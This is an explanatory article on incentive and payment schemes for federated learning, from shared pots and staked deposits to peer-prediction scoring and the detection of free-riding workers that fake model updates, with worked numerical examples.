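Charities have long used a similar scheme to raise money. *Financing Public Goods by Means of Lotteries* (Morgan, 2000) analyses a raffle in which a charity announces a fixed prize, sells tickets, and spends whatever is left after paying for the prize on a public good. When people simply donate, they give too little, for the same reason that workers do. Buying a raffle ticket benefits everyone else, as a donation does, but it also lowers their chances of winning. This partly offsets the benefit to them, so people spend more on tickets than they would have donated, and the raffle funds more of the public good even after paying for the prize.

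Morgan shows that for people who care only about their average winnings, this raffle is equivalent to a rebate in which the charity returns a fixed sum to donors in proportion to what they gave. The shared pot in the ten-worker example works the same way, except that the workers contribute data and the money comes from fees.

A charity has to pay for its raffle prize out of ticket sales, so in Morgan's model a larger prize brings the amount left for the fund closer to the optimum but never all the way to it. Suppose ten donors value a public fund in the same way that the ten workers value data. Voluntary donations would raise 100, and the optimum is 316. A raffle with a prize of 316 would leave 158 for the fund, a prize of 1,000 would leave 200, and a prize of 10,000 would leave 283. The federation reaches the optimum with a pot of only 316 because the fees pay for the pot and all the data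 goes into the model. But it can collect those fees only because it can refuse the model to anyone who does not pay, whereas a charity cannot keep people who don't buy tickets out of a public park.

A raffle whose prize is a percentage of ticket sales does no better than asking for donations, according to Morgan. Each ticket reduces other people's chances but also makes the prize bigger, and the two effects cancel out. The same would happen in a federation that charged workers per sample and then refunded them per sample. The pot changes something only if its size is fixed in advance, as it is when workers pay equal fees on joining.

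Morgan also finds that donations can leave a worthwhile public good with no funding, whereas a raffle always raises something for it. This result may not extend to a model that takes too many resources for any one worker to start. Morgan assumes that the first unit of the public good is the most valuable, but a model may be useless until it has been trained on several hundred samples.

Morgan and Sefton (2000), in *Funding Public Goods with Lotteries*, tested the theory on people in a laboratory. Lotteries funded more of the public good than voluntary contributions did, and the number of tickets people bought varied with the size of the prize. This is good evidence that people respond to a shared pot roughly as the theory predicts. But ticket purchases are easier to verify than a federated worker's contribution, because nobody else can see the work behind it.

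### Charges that vary with the contribution

Some schemes combine a charge for joining with a penalty for contributing too little. Bornstein and colleagues use a penalty that shrinks as a worker gets closer to its target. In their ten-worker example, the target is the 100 samples the worker would have used alone. With the penalty at a middling setting, a worker's loss is 155 if it meets the target, 169 if it supplies 50 samples, and 210 if it supplies nothing, which is worse than training alone.

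A worker that meets its target still pays a penalty of 45, which would reach zero only at about 191 samples. This 45 acts as a fixed cost and affects only whether the worker joins. The worker contributes because the penalty falls as it adds samples. At the target, one more sample reduces the penalty by 0.99 and improves the worker's own model by 0.01, which together equal the sample's cost of 1.

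Bornstein and colleagues then add a contract fee equal to everything the worker still stands to gain from joining, which is another 45 here. It works like a Disneyland entry charge that takes the visitor's whole benefit. The server doesn't keep the money. It puts the workers into random groups of three and pays the one whose reported cost per sample is in the middle. In the example, unpaid workers end up with a loss of 200, the same as training alone, and paid workers with a loss of about 79. This refund doesn't depend on how much data a worker supplied. It is meant to stop workers from lying about their costs, because a worker that exaggerates or understates its cost is less likely to be in the middle.

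Alkarmi and colleagues adapt an older mechanism from economics that refunds each worker's costs and taxes the worker on its benefit from the federation. The tax is the value to the worker of one more sample, multiplied by the number of samples in the federation that are useful to it. In the ten-worker example, both the refund and the tax are 31.6, so no money changes hands, and the result is the same as with the shared pot. When workers differ, the charge is no longer fixed, and a hospital that gets more help from the others' data pays more.

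This mechanism always produces the contributions that are best for the group. Alkarmi and colleagues also prove that no worker does worse than it would alone, as long as nobody's data harms anyone else's model. A worker whose data does more harm than good overall would be better off staying out. But every worker has to propose a contribution for every member and a price for each member's data, and the proofs require that each worker's data be useful to at least three members. Morgan notes that people in laboratory tests of similarly elaborate schemes often did not behave as the theory predicted.

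Other researchers have studied the same combination of payments. *Incentives in Federated Learning*, by Murhekar, Yuan and colleagues, designs payments that maximise total benefit and sum to zero across the federation. In *Incentivizing Inclusive Contributions in Model Sharing Markets* (2025), workers swap models directly, and in each round a worker either pays for what it received or earns money for what it gave.

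*Incentives in Federated Learning with Heterogeneous Agents* examines payments that refund each worker's contribution plus or minus a constant. Like a fixed fee, the constant changes how much money a worker has but not what it should do. For two workers, the researchers prove that under certain conditions this is the only kind of contribution-based payment that keeps both honest. No such scheme balances the budget, so the federation's organiser has to put in money.

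### Paying for the model instead of training it

When a federation shares out its fees, a passive worker no longer gets the model for free, because its fee goes to the workers that trained it. Suppose one of the ten workers can collect only 5 samples. With a fee of 31.6, it gets back about 5 and pays the rest, contributing money in place of data. Its loss is 63.5, almost the same as everyone else's.

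Li, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Federated Learning with Non-Monotonic Network Effects*, make this choice explicit. In their system a worker can stay out, help to train the model, or buy it at a price p. A worker that trains gets the model and a reward r, and bears a training cost C. Both kinds of worker get the same model, so its value doesn't affect the choice between them. A worker will prefer training to buying if

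r + p > C

Raising the price by $10 therefore encourages training as much as raising the reward by $10, and it also brings in money from the buyers. If training costs a hospital $40 and the reward is $25, the hospital will buy the model if the price is $10 but train if the price is $20. A plain fee doesn't have this effect because contributors pay it too.

The organiser passes all the buyers' payments on to the workers that train, and adds its own money if the payments fall short. In tests on real devices, the system cut this extra spending by up to 93 per cent compared with existing mechanisms. Each worker in the model either trains on all its data or doesn't train at all, so the results show how a price affects passive workers, but not how it affects under-contributors.

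Letting workers pay is also useful because adding participants does not always improve the model. In the analysis by Li and colleagues, averaging many models cancels out the noise from small datasets, but mixing data from workers who differ adds error. Suppose a large hospital's own model has an error of 1, each small hospital has a tenth as much data and an error of 10, and differences between hospitals add 0.1. If the large hospital joins with one small hospital, the formula gives an error of 2.8. With ten small hospitals, the error is 0.93, slightly lower than that of the large hospital's own model.

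This formula gives every worker's model equal weight. Federated averaging gives more weight to workers with more data, which would prevent much of the damage. In some cases, though, a federation will still do better to accept a small hospital's payment instead of its updates.

### When a fee has no effect

A fee stops preventing free-riding if outsiders can obtain the model anyway. Suppose the ten workers adopt the shared pot with a fee of 31.6, but the federation publishes its model. A worker that leaves pays no fee and collects no data. The remaining nine still supply about 288 samples, so the loss of the worker that left falls from 63 to 35. The others have the same reason to leave, and they do so one after another until a single worker supplies 100 samples and nine outsiders use the resulting model for free.

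The model does not need to be completely secret. In this example, members would still prefer to stay if the best copy an outsider could get were no better than a model trained on about 158 samples. A federation that regularly updates its model might meet this condition even if old versions leaked, but publishing the latest version would end the scheme.

Witt and colleagues recognise that they have to keep unregistered workers out, and they suggest two ways to do it. The federation can run its smart contract on a blockchain that only members can read, or it can shuffle the public examples so that an outsider who copies the labels won't know which images they belong to.

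They do not consider their system suitable for the public blockchains of the time, partly because outsiders could read the combined labels there without staking a deposit.

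## How does a federation with staked deposits run, step by step?

In the 2021 system of Witt and colleagues, for example, a smart contract pays workers out of their own deposits. Suppose ten banks use this system to improve models that read handwritten digits on cheques, and none can share its cheque images.

### Agreeing on the rules and paying in

The banks start by choosing a public set of unlabelled images, say 1,000 handwritten digits, and the ten possible labels, 0 to 9. They also agree on a deposit, say $100 each, and on a penalty, β, and a scaling factor, λ, that converts points into money. The contract will use β and λ to calculate payments. One of the banks or an outside party then places the contract on a blockchain.

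A bank registers by sending $100 to the contract from its blockchain address, and the contract accepts only addresses on its list of permitted members. Without the list, one organisation could register under several names and have them agree with each other. Witt and colleagues leave the choice of members to the federation and suggest it could rely on reputation or compulsory registration.

Registration excludes outsiders only if the federation also hides the results from them, using a members-only blockchain or shuffled images. Neither measure stops a registered bank from sharing the labels with outsiders.

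### Training and labelling

Each bank trains a model on its own cheques. The banks exchange only labels, so their models can have different designs, and a small bank can use a small model. The federation can also require a minimum accuracy before anyone continues.

For each public image, the model then gives a probability for every digit. The bank submits only the most likely digit. If the model gives a 70 per cent chance of a 4 and a 25 per cent chance of a 9, the bank submits "4". This discards the probabilities, but it makes the submissions small enough for a blockchain. A set of 40,000 labels fits into about 20 kilobytes, whereas a model with 23 million weights takes about 92 megabytes. Labels are also easy to compare, since two of them either match or don't.

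Each bank also counts how often it used each label, so the contract has less to compute. The contract doesn't use a bank's own count to score that bank, so a false count can only change its rivals' scores. A bank that overstated how often it used "7" would make 7s look more common and so less valuable to the others. It would lose its deposit if the false count were detected, but Witt and colleagues leave the method of detection to whoever builds the system.

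### Committing before revealing

The banks can read each other's submissions on the blockchain, so a lazy bank could wait for the others to publish their labels and copy them. To prevent this, the banks submit their labels in two stages.

In the first stage, each bank sends the contract a hash of its submission. A hash is a short string calculated from a file, and nobody can work backwards from it to the file or find a different file that produces the same string. The bank calculates the hash from its labels, its counts and a random number called a salt. Without the salt, a rival could guess a likely set of labels, hash it, and check whether the strings matched.

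The first stage ends when enough banks have committed or time runs out. In the second stage, each bank sends its actual labels, counts and salt. The contract recalculates the hash and rejects the submission if the result doesn't match the committed hash, so a bank cannot change its labels after seeing another bank's.

A bank that commits but never reveals loses its deposit, and the federation expels it. Without this penalty, a bank could read the other labels as they appeared, work out that it would score badly, and withdraw.

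In the published version, the hash covers the labels, the counts and the salt, but not the address of the bank that sent it. A lazy bank could copy another bank's hash in the first stage, wait for that bank to reveal, and then send the same labels and salt. The contract would accept them. The federation can prevent this by adding each bank's address to the hashed data, because a copied hash would then fail the check.

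A passive bank that submits nothing earns nothing and so loses its $100, although it can still download the agreed labels. A pretender that makes up its labels passes every check described so far, so the score is the only defence against it.

### Scoring labels without an answer key

For each image, the contract takes the label that most banks chose as the agreed label. Nobody knows the correct labels, so the contract cannot mark each bank's work against them. It compares each bank's labels with those of the other banks, its peers:

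points for a label = (average over peers of 1/R for a match and 0 otherwise) − β

R is the share of that label among all the labels the other banks submitted. If a tenth of those labels are "4", matching a peer on a 4 earns 10 points before the penalty.

Dividing by the label's frequency comes from *Peer Truth Serum* (Faltings, Jurca and Radanovic, 2017), a method for paying people for measurements and opinions that nobody can check, such as product ratings. A fixed payment for agreement would be easy to exploit. If hospitals label X-rays and 90 per cent of the X-rays are healthy, a pretender could answer "healthy" every time and agree with honest peers on about 90 per cent of the images.

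Dividing by the frequency removes this advantage. Always answering "healthy" earns 0.9 × (1/0.9) = 1 point per image on average, and always answering "pneumonia" earns 0.1 × (1/0.1) = 1 point. Every blind guess therefore earns an average of 1 point, which a penalty of β = 1 reduces to zero.

With ten equally common digits, suppose honest banks agree with each other on 80 per cent of images:

| Strategy | Points before penalty | β = 1 | β = 5 |
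|---|---|---|---|
| Honest work | 0.8 × 10 = 8 | 7 | 3 |
| Random labels | 0.1 × 10 = 1 | 0 | −4 |

The 80 per cent is a rate of agreement, which is lower than the banks' accuracy. If two models are each right about 89 per cent of the time and make unrelated mistakes, they agree about 80 per cent of the time.

Raising β lowers both strategies' scores by the same amount, so honest work always earns 7 points more per label. A higher β turns the pretender's score from zero into a loss, and it also gives honest banks a reason to skip images they are unsure about.

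Witt and colleagues' pseudocode for the contract differs slightly from their definition of R. It adds up the labels of the other nine banks but divides by the number of labels from all ten. Every label then looks rarer than it is, and random labels earn 0.11 points at β = 1 instead of zero. With three banks they would earn 0.5, so a small federation should correct the formula.

The banks could also all agree to submit the same label for every image. In the original scheme by Faltings and colleagues, this is an equilibrium, because a bank that submits a different label matches nobody and earns nothing. It could even pay well, because R comes from earlier reports and the banks could choose a label that used to be rare. Witt and colleagues calculate R from the current labels, so if everyone submits "7", R rises to 1 and each label earns 1 − β. No bank has a reason to deviate alone in this version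 either, but the banks earn far less than they would from honest work.

### When a bank should skip an image

Let A be a bank's chance of matching a peer on a particular image, and c the cost of labelling it. The bank expects to earn λ(A/R − β) − c, so it should submit a label only if

A ≥ R × (β + c/λ)

With ten equally common digits and a negligible labelling cost, the threshold is 10 per cent at β = 1 and 50 per cent at β = 5. If labelling costs the equivalent of one point, the thresholds rise to 20 and 60 per cent. The federation can use β to set how confident a worker must be.

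Witt and colleagues estimate A by multiplying the model's overall accuracy by the probability it gives to its chosen label. If a model is 90 per cent accurate and gives a 70 per cent chance of a 4, A is 63 per cent, so the bank should submit the label at β = 5. This is only a rule of thumb, because if the model's probabilities are reliable, the 70 per cent already allows for its mistakes and multiplying by 90 per cent counts them twice. The estimate also assumes that the bank's cheques resemble the public images.

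A cannot exceed 100 per cent, so under the formula no worker gains from submitting a label whose share is above 1/β. This limits how large β can be. With ten equally common digits, β can go up to 10. If 90 per cent of X-rays are healthy, any β above 1.11 makes "healthy" a losing answer even for a radiologist who is certain. But random labels lose points only if β is above 1, so a federation with one very common label can punish guessing only slightly.

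### Why rare labels can tempt an honest worker to misreport

The score can also reward a worker for giving an answer it thinks is wrong. Suppose that 90 per cent of the X-rays are healthy, and a hospital's model gives a particular scan an 80 per cent chance of being healthy and a 20 per cent chance of showing pneumonia. If peers are likely to label the scan in the same proportions, the expected points before the penalty are

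"healthy": 0.8 / 0.9 = 0.89

"pneumonia": 0.2 / 0.1 = 2

The hospital earns more than twice as much by reporting pneumonia, although it believes the scan is four times as likely to be healthy as to show pneumonia. Changing β doesn't affect which report earns more, because the contract subtracts it either way. Witt and colleagues use these probabilities to illustrate the limits of their system.

The score favours the label whose probability has risen by the largest factor above its usual level. Here the chance of pneumonia has doubled from 10 to 20 per cent, while the chance of a healthy scan has fallen from 90 to 80. Honest reporting pays best only if the label a worker thinks most likely is also the one that has risen by the largest factor. Researchers call this the self-predicting condition, and it always holds when all labels are equally common. With the X-rays, a hospital trying to maximise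 its score would report "healthy" only when it was more than 90 per cent sure.

Faltings and colleagues find that with two possible answers, the condition holds whenever observing an answer makes a worker think it more likely that a peer observed the same one. This is true of the hospitals on average, since more than 90 per cent of the scans that a competent model calls healthy will be healthy. But a model gives a separate probability for each scan, so the hospital can pick out the doubtful ones and change its answer on those.

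Faltings and colleagues prove that no scoring rule based only on workers' answers can make honesty the best choice for every prior belief a worker might hold. If hospitals followed the incentive to misreport, the majority vote would label too many healthy scans as pneumonia, and every member's model would learn the error.

### Turning points into dollars

The last step before payment converts each participant's points into a share of the deposits. Witt and colleagues don't give a rule for setting λ so that the payments add up to the pool, and they set λ to 1 in all their experiments.

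The simplest way to return more than the stake to above-average workers is to divide the pool in proportion to points. Suppose nine banks work honestly, a tenth submits random labels, and β is 1. Each honest bank earns about 6.2 points per label instead of 7, because one of its peers is guessing. The tenth bank earns no points. Each honest bank therefore receives $111 from the $1,000 pool, and the tenth loses its $100 stake.

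Under this rule, β also determines how much a bank loses if it contributes less than the others. Suppose all ten banks do real work, but one trains less than the others and matches its peers on 70 per cent of images instead of 80. It gets back about $88 of its $100 at β = 1 and about $71 at β = 5.

Proportional sharing makes λ depend on the results, because a point is worth the pool divided by the total number of points. In the example with one pretender, that comes to about 1.8 cents. But the banks need to know λ beforehand to decide which images are worth labelling. If they fix it in advance, the payments won't match the pool. At 1 cent per point, the nine honest banks would receive a total of $560, and the contract would have $440 left over. At 2 cents, it would owe them $1,120, more than it holds.

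The contract also needs a rule for negative scores, because it cannot take more than a bank's deposit. A pretender that scores −4,000 points therefore loses the same $100 as one that scores zero. If the federation instead returned every deposit and paid a bonus for points, a pretender with zero points would get its $100 back and keep the improved model.

### Learning from the agreed labels

Once the contract has settled the payments, each bank downloads the agreed labels and trains its own model on the public images for a few more passes, a step known as distillation. A bank whose customers rarely write cheques with 7s in them can learn to recognise 7s from the other banks' labels.

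If the federation repeats the procedure, Witt and colleagues recommend lowering λ each time, because most labels will not change from one round to the next. Repetition also lets a pretender submit the previous round's agreed labels without doing any work. Committing and revealing do not prevent this, because every member already has those labels.

### What the experiments showed

Witt and colleagues simulated a single round with ten workers. Each worker trained LeNet, a small image-recognition network, on private handwritten digits from the EMNIST collection, then labelled public digits from another collection, MNIST. Both collections come from handwriting samples gathered by the same US standards institute, so the public images closely resembled the private ones. A federation whose public data differed more from its members' own would probably get less reliable labels.

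The researchers varied how evenly the digits were spread among the workers, from a similar mix for everyone to a split where some workers had hardly any examples of certain digits. Every worker's model improved substantially after learning from the agreed labels. The amount of private data affected accuracy more than the amount of public data, but public data also mattered, especially when the digits were unevenly spread.

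To represent differences in effort, Witt and colleagues stopped some workers' training early and gave some workers less data. Workers with more accurate models or more data earned more. In another test, workers with very uneven data could skip images when their confidence was low. The researchers conclude that a suitable β can keep poor labels out of the vote.

They then replaced some of the honest workers with pretenders that labelled at random. Honest workers earned more than pretenders even when a large share of the federation was guessing. The scoring rule explains why, but it also means that pretenders lower honest workers' scores. If honest banks match each other 80 per cent of the time, an honest bank earns 8 points from each honest peer and 1 from each random one. If four of the other nine banks guess, its average falls to 4.9 points before the penalty. At β = 5, honest work would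 then lose points, and the banks would do better to skip every image.

In the collusion test, some workers trained properly but agreed to report every digit from 0 to 4 as "0" and every digit from 5 to 9 as "9". They matched one another more often but earned less than the honest workers. If all ten workers did this, there would be only two labels, each worth 2 points, so even perfect agreement would earn 2 − β. Honest workers do well even when outnumbered, because they still match each other on the digits that the colluders never report, and those labels are rare. With perfectly accurate models, two honest workers among eight colluders would earn about 8.4 points per label before the penalty, and the colluders about 2.

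Pretenders could collude more effectively by sharing a list of made-up labels, so that they agree with one another on every image, while honest banks agree on 80 per cent. This strategy succeeds once half of the federation joins in. If four of the ten banks did this, each would earn 4.0 points per label before the penalty and each honest bank would earn 4.9. If five did, each pretender would earn 5.0 and each honest bank 4.1. Witt and colleagues did not test this strategy.

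The experiments included no passive workers or labour costs. They also did not test the rare-label problem, because each digit makes up about a tenth of the public images. Better work earned a higher score, but the experiments do not show that the extra money would cover the cost of the work.

### Later versions

The journal version, *Decentralized and Incentivized Federated Learning* (Witt, Zafar and colleagues, 2023), appeared in a 2024 issue of *IEEE Transactions on Services Computing*. It keeps the main design and presents the system's low computing requirements as the main advance over earlier blockchain schemes.

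*Democratizing Federated Learning with Blockchain and Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Witt, Toyoda and colleagues, 2026) makes a larger change. Its eight-step outline no longer requires a deposit in every case. The paper suggests one for workers who are anonymous or want the trained model themselves, and otherwise proposes admitting only workers the federation already knows.

A stake makes sense when workers are anonymous or want the model. An anonymous worker could cheat and return under another name, so the federation needs a deposit it can take. A worker that wants the model gains from registering and doing nothing, as the passive bank does. But if a company hires workers to train a model that only the company will use, it can refuse to pay a worker that submits nothing.

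The 2026 outline also changes how the contract handles submissions. Workers store their labels outside the blockchain and commit a hash of a pointer to the file. A random-number service then pairs the workers, and they reveal their pointers after the pairing. The service also chooses which examples the contract scores. A pretender therefore cannot know in advance which worker it will be paired with or which examples will be scored, and the contract doesn't have to compare every pair of workers on every image.

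The outline is a concept without experiments, and its designers list several gaps. They have not decided who combines the workers' updates. They also note that peer truth serum needs the frequency of every label across the federation, so someone has to see all the reports before the contract can pay anyone.

Witt, Toyoda and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge-Free Correlated Agreement for Incentivizing Federated Learning*, remove that requirement with a simpler score. A worker earns a point if its label for an image matches a peer's label for the same image, and loses a point if its label for a second image matches the peer's label for a third. If the ten digits are equally common and honest workers agree on 80 per cent of images, honest labels earn 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 points on average and random labels earn 0.1 − 0.1 = 0. If everyone always gives the same label, each worker gains and loses a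 point every time, so the score is also zero.

The new score does not need a public dataset either. Workers can report whether training pushed each weight up or down, and the score compares those directions. When Witt and colleagues tested this on adapting language models to general text, finance, medicine and programming, workers that sent empty or random updates earned almost nothing, and those that reversed the directions earned strongly negative scores. In a test on photographs of circuit boards, with five workers and 672 images, a worker with poor data earned less. The researchers prove that, for tasks with two equally common labels, honest reporting earns the most as long as fewer than half of the workers are malicious.

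Workers still have a reason to report rare labels falsely. Each label a worker submits is as likely to be used against it, in a comparison on unrelated images, as it is to be used in its favor. For the doubtful X-ray, reporting "healthy" therefore earns 0.8 − 0.9 = −0.1 on average, while reporting "pneumonia" earns 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1. The proof of honesty avoids this case by assuming that a worker first reduces each image to a single label and forgets how sure it was. The researchers have not combined the score with deposits, because they leave implementing it in a smart contract to future work.

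Running costs may now be less of an obstacle than in 2021, when Witt and colleagues ruled out public blockchains partly because of their cost. Comparing every worker with every other makes the work grow with the square of their number. Witt and colleagues proposed having only two workers label each image, which greatly reduces the work, but a vote cannot settle a disagreement between them. In *SettleFL*, Liang, Hua and colleagues (2026) tested a system that settles rewards on public blockchains and found it practical with 800 participants. Outsiders could still read the labels on a public blockchain unless the federation shuffled its images.

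## How can a federation tell real work from pretence?

A deposit deters pretenders only if the federation can catch them. A peer-consistency score can catch them when workers submit labels, but most federations exchange model updates, and honest workers send different updates because they train on different data. The server has to judge whether a list of perhaps millions of numbers came from real training. Recent detectors catch nearly all pretenders in small experiments, but they also flag honest workers, especially those with unusual data. Most detectors also need access to each worker's update, which many federations hide to protect privacy.

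### What pretenders send

The simplest free-rider returns the model it has just received, which Fraboni, Vidal and Lorenzi (2021) call plain free-riding in *Free-rider Attacks on Model Aggregation in Federated Learning*. The server can detect this at once, because subtracting the model it sent from the one it got back leaves only zeros. A disguised free-rider adds a little random noise to imitate the irregularity of real training. Honest updates usually shrink as the model improves, so a careful free-rider also reduces its noise over time.

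Lin, Du and Liu (2019), in *Free-riders in Federated Learning*, had earlier described two other ways to fake an update. A pretender can send random numbers of about the right size, or work out how the shared model changed in the previous round and send that change again. The reused change is the average of everyone's contributions to that round, so it points in a sensible direction. Two pretenders that do this send identical updates, which gives them away unless each adds its own noise.

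### Why the model still improves

The federation cannot find pretenders by waiting for a bad model, because training usually succeeds in spite of them. Fraboni and colleagues explain this through the averaging step. If honest workers declare a share h of all the examples and the pretenders return the model unchanged, then

new model = h × (honest workers' average) + (1 − h) × (old model)

Free-riders who return the model unchanged slow training, because averaging in their copies makes each round's update smaller. Training still ends at the same model, because once the honest workers have no more changes to make, their models match the free-riders' copies.

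Suppose each round of honest training closes 80 per cent of the gap between the model and its optimum. Without pretenders, the model gets within 1 per cent of the optimum in about 3 rounds. If pretenders account for half of the declared examples, each round closes only 40 per cent of the gap, and the honest workers must train for about 9 rounds to make the same progress. If pretenders account for 90 per cent, the honest workers must train for about 55 rounds.

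The noise that free-riders add to disguise themselves averages out to zero, but it makes the final model less predictable, especially when they claim to have many examples. The proof assumes a simplified model of training in which each worker's error forms a smooth bowl around its lowest point.

Fraboni and colleagues also ran experiments with five honest workers, including one in which a model learned to predict the next character in Shakespeare. When pretenders declared 15 per cent of the data, the model performed about as well as one trained by honest workers alone. At 50 per cent, training was slightly slower. At 90 per cent, with 45 pretenders, training was too slow to finish in the planned number of rounds, although the model's accuracy was similar because accuracy on this task levels off early.

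### Looking for unusual updates

Lin and colleagues treated detection as a search for outliers. They first tried an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses each update and then tries to rebuild it. An unusual update should be harder to rebuild. But in a test with 100 workers, the one free-rider, which sent very small random numbers, had the smallest rebuilding error, probably because such small numbers were easy to reproduce.

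The final detector, STD-DAGMM, combines the summary and the rebuilding error with a measure of how much the numbers in the update vary. It then scores how unlikely that combination is among the workers' updates. In tests with a single pretender, including one that reused past changes with added noise, the pretender got the highest score. With 20 pretenders among 100 workers, no cut-off score cleanly separated them from the honest workers. All these tests used one collection of handwritten digits and a small network.

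An outlier detector such as STD-DAGMM depends on pretenders being rare, and *FRIDA* (Recasens, Horváth and colleagues, 2024) later confirmed this weakness with larger numbers of pretenders. It reports F1 scores, which combine the share of pretenders caught with the share of accusations that are correct. A score of 1 means that the server flagged every pretender and nobody else. In tests with 100 workers, STD-DAGMM scored between 0.29 and 0.71 with 10 pretenders, depending on the form of pretence, and at most 0.05 with 40.

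The updates of colluding pretenders can be too similar to one another rather than too different from everyone else's. *A correlation analysis-based federated learning framework for defending against collusion-free-riding attacks* (Xue, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) uses correlation between workers to counter them. Honest updates also resemble one another, since the workers are learning the same task, so the server has to find pairs that are more alike than honest pairs. Recasens and colleagues tried a crude comparison of each worker's update with that of one other worker chosen at random, and the F1 score never exceeded 0.37 with 100 workers, although their pretenders were not colluding.

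### Counting how often weights change

An update shows the result of training but not the steps that led to it. In *Rethinking the Defense Against Free-rider Attack*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2022) ask workers for a record of those steps. During local training, each worker counts how often each weight in the network's next-to-last layer changes by more than the average amount, and sends the table of counts with its update. In real training, some weights repeatedly change a lot while others hardly change. A free-rider that makes up only the final weights has no such history, and its forged table typically contains only zeros and the highest possible count.

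The server compares the tables, separates the workers into two groups, and gives each group its own model. In one test on handwritten digits, one of ten workers reused past changes. Without the defence, called WEF-Defense, that worker obtained a model that was 98 per cent accurate. With it, the worker's model was 9.5 per cent accurate, no better than guessing among ten digits. The defence was less effective on customer records from a Portuguese bank, where it cut the free-rider's accuracy from 85 to 64 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

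WEF-Defense adds up the counts over all rounds, which makes a worker that always pretends easier to spot, but one that starts honestly and pretends later harder to spot. In the tests in *Dynamic Free-Rider Detection in Cross-Silo Federated Learning via Simulated Attack Patterns* (Nakamura, 2026), all ten workers trained properly for two rounds, then three began to pretend. Against pretenders that reused past changes, WEF-Defense had F1 scores between 0.10 and 0.78, depending on the data. Judging each round separately helped against noisy fakes but did little against reused changes.

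A reused change comes from models that the server sent out. In Nakamura's solution, the server therefore calculates the table that a worker would produce by copying the last change, and looks for workers whose tables resemble it. It also compares the workers' tables with one another, which catches random updates. The server flags a whole group of workers if the group stands clearly apart on these two measures and at least half of its members exceed the cut-off on one of them.

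With one pretender among ten workers, the method achieved an F1 score of at least 0.90 in 39 of 40 combinations of dataset, data distribution and form of pretence, and 0.86 in the remaining one. The table below covers pretenders that reuse past changes and fake the intermediate steps. Its rates of wrongly flagged workers are Nakamura's own when there are no pretenders, and are calculated from the other published figures when there are some.

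| Data | Pretenders among ten workers | Pretenders caught per round | Honest workers wrongly flagged per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income records | 0 | none to catch | 8.8% |
| Income records | 1 | 100% | about 1% |
| Income records | 4 | 97% | about 1% |
| Photographs | 0 | none to catch | 9.7% |
| Photographs | 1 | 100% | under 1% |
| Photographs | 4 | 100% | under 1% |

False alarms are most common when everyone is honest. One of the two cut-offs is just below the highest score in the federation, so at least one worker always exceeds it. The server then relies on the grouping step to show that no worker is an outlier, and that step sometimes fails. With ten honest workers and a 9.7 per cent false-alarm rate, the server would wrongly flag about one worker per round. Over the 80 rounds of the photograph test, it would wrongly flag each worker about eight times.

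A single flag is therefore weak grounds for taking anyone's deposit. Nakamura uses flags only to leave the flagged updates out of that round's average, which changed the model's accuracy by about one percentage point at most. Every worker, flagged or not, still receives the same model, and Nakamura leaves designing suitable incentives to future work.

The method assumes that fewer than half of the workers are pretending and that all workers use a network of the same shape. It also relies on tables that the workers fill in themselves, so a worker that trains honestly for a while could learn what a genuine table looks like and forge one later. Nakamura suggests choosing the layer at random each time, so that a forger would have to prepare tables for many layers and might find it less work to train.

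### When honest workers' data differ

Detectors that look for unusual workers have trouble when honest workers are unusual too. In a federation of nineteen general hospitals and one eye clinic, the clinic's updates would look odd in every round, so repeating the check would not clear it. In Nakamura's worst result, one honest worker's table happened to resemble the pattern of a reused change, and the false alarms lowered the average of five runs.

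In *FRIDA*, Recasens and colleagues look for evidence that workers have trained, using techniques that attackers developed to extract private information from models. In one approach, the server sends every worker the same 100 labelled examples each round and requires them to train on these as well as their own data. The server then tests whether a worker's model makes smaller errors on the planted examples, or whether its update points in the direction that training on them would produce.

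In the other approach, which needs no planted examples, the server estimates the mix of labels in a worker's data from the last layer of the worker's update. It can check how much the estimate changes between rounds, since honest workers' estimates should vary by similar amounts. It can also check whether the mix looks made up. Pure noise tends to produce an estimate with equal shares of every label, and a reused change tends to produce the average mix of the whole federation.

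The researchers tested these checks on eight workers with 4,000 photographs each, in ten categories. One of them faked its work and adjusted the size of its update to match the honest workers' updates.

| What the server checks | F1, similar data | F1, moderately different data | F1, very different data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors on planted examples | 0.94 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Direction of the update compared with planted examples | 0.86 | 0.73 | 0.34 |
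| Change in the estimated label mix between rounds | 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.20 |
| Whether the estimated label mix looks made up | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.66 |
| Size of the update | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.56 |

Every check got worse as participants' data became more different. But with photographs in 100 categories, checking whether the label mix looked made up still scored at least 0.98 at all three levels of difference, because a longer list of labels gives the server more to compare.

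For most of these checks, Recasens and colleagues flag a worker whose score is more than one standard deviation from the average. If honest workers' scores followed a bell curve, this rule would flag about a third of them even in a federation with no pretenders. The rule is useful for comparing detectors, but a federation that confiscated deposits on this basis would punish honest workers and soon drive many of them away.

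Comparing an update's direction with the planted examples avoids this problem because the server tests each worker separately. With 100 workers who held similar data, this check scored between 0.90 and 0.97, whether 10, 20 or 40 of them were pretending. Its weakness is that the worker knows which examples are planted. A worker that trained only on those passed, although the check on errors still exposed it.

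Measuring how much a worker contributed is harder than detecting that it did nothing. Ukaye, Abdu-Aguye and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Free Contribution Estimation in Federated Learning using Gradient von Neumann Entropy*, score workers by how evenly the last layer of an update spreads across the labels. When three workers had equal amounts of data but different numbers of labels, those with more labels scored higher and trained better models on their own. But the score distinguishes poorly between workers that have balanced labels but different amounts of data. A hospital might score about the same whether it labelled 1,000 X-rays or 8,000. To help with such cases, Ukaye and colleagues add a second measure, based on how well an update agrees with the shared one.

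### Checking some workers at random

A federation doesn't have to check every update if workers cannot predict which ones it will check. *A Game Theory Reward Model for Federated Learning with Probabilistic Verification* (Auricchio, Clough and colleagues, 2025) builds on proof of training, a procedure that lets the server verify that a worker trained honestly and correctly. Producing, sending and verifying proofs for every worker in every round would take too many resources, so the server chooses a reward and, for each worker, a probability of being checked.

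A simplified version shows the trade-off. Suppose training costs a worker c, the reward is R, the server checks a worker with probability p, and a pretender that it catches gets nothing. Honest work earns R − c and pretending earns (1 − p)·R on average, so honest work pays at least as well if

p·R ≥ c

If training costs a worker $40, the server must check 40 per cent of workers to deter pretence when the reward is $100, and 20 per cent when it is $200. If each check costs $1,000, the server spends least with the $200 reward, an average of $400 per worker including $200 for checks. With a $100 reward it would spend $500, and if it checked everyone and paid only $40, it would spend $1,040. Requiring a deposit would give pretenders more to lose, so the server could check less often.

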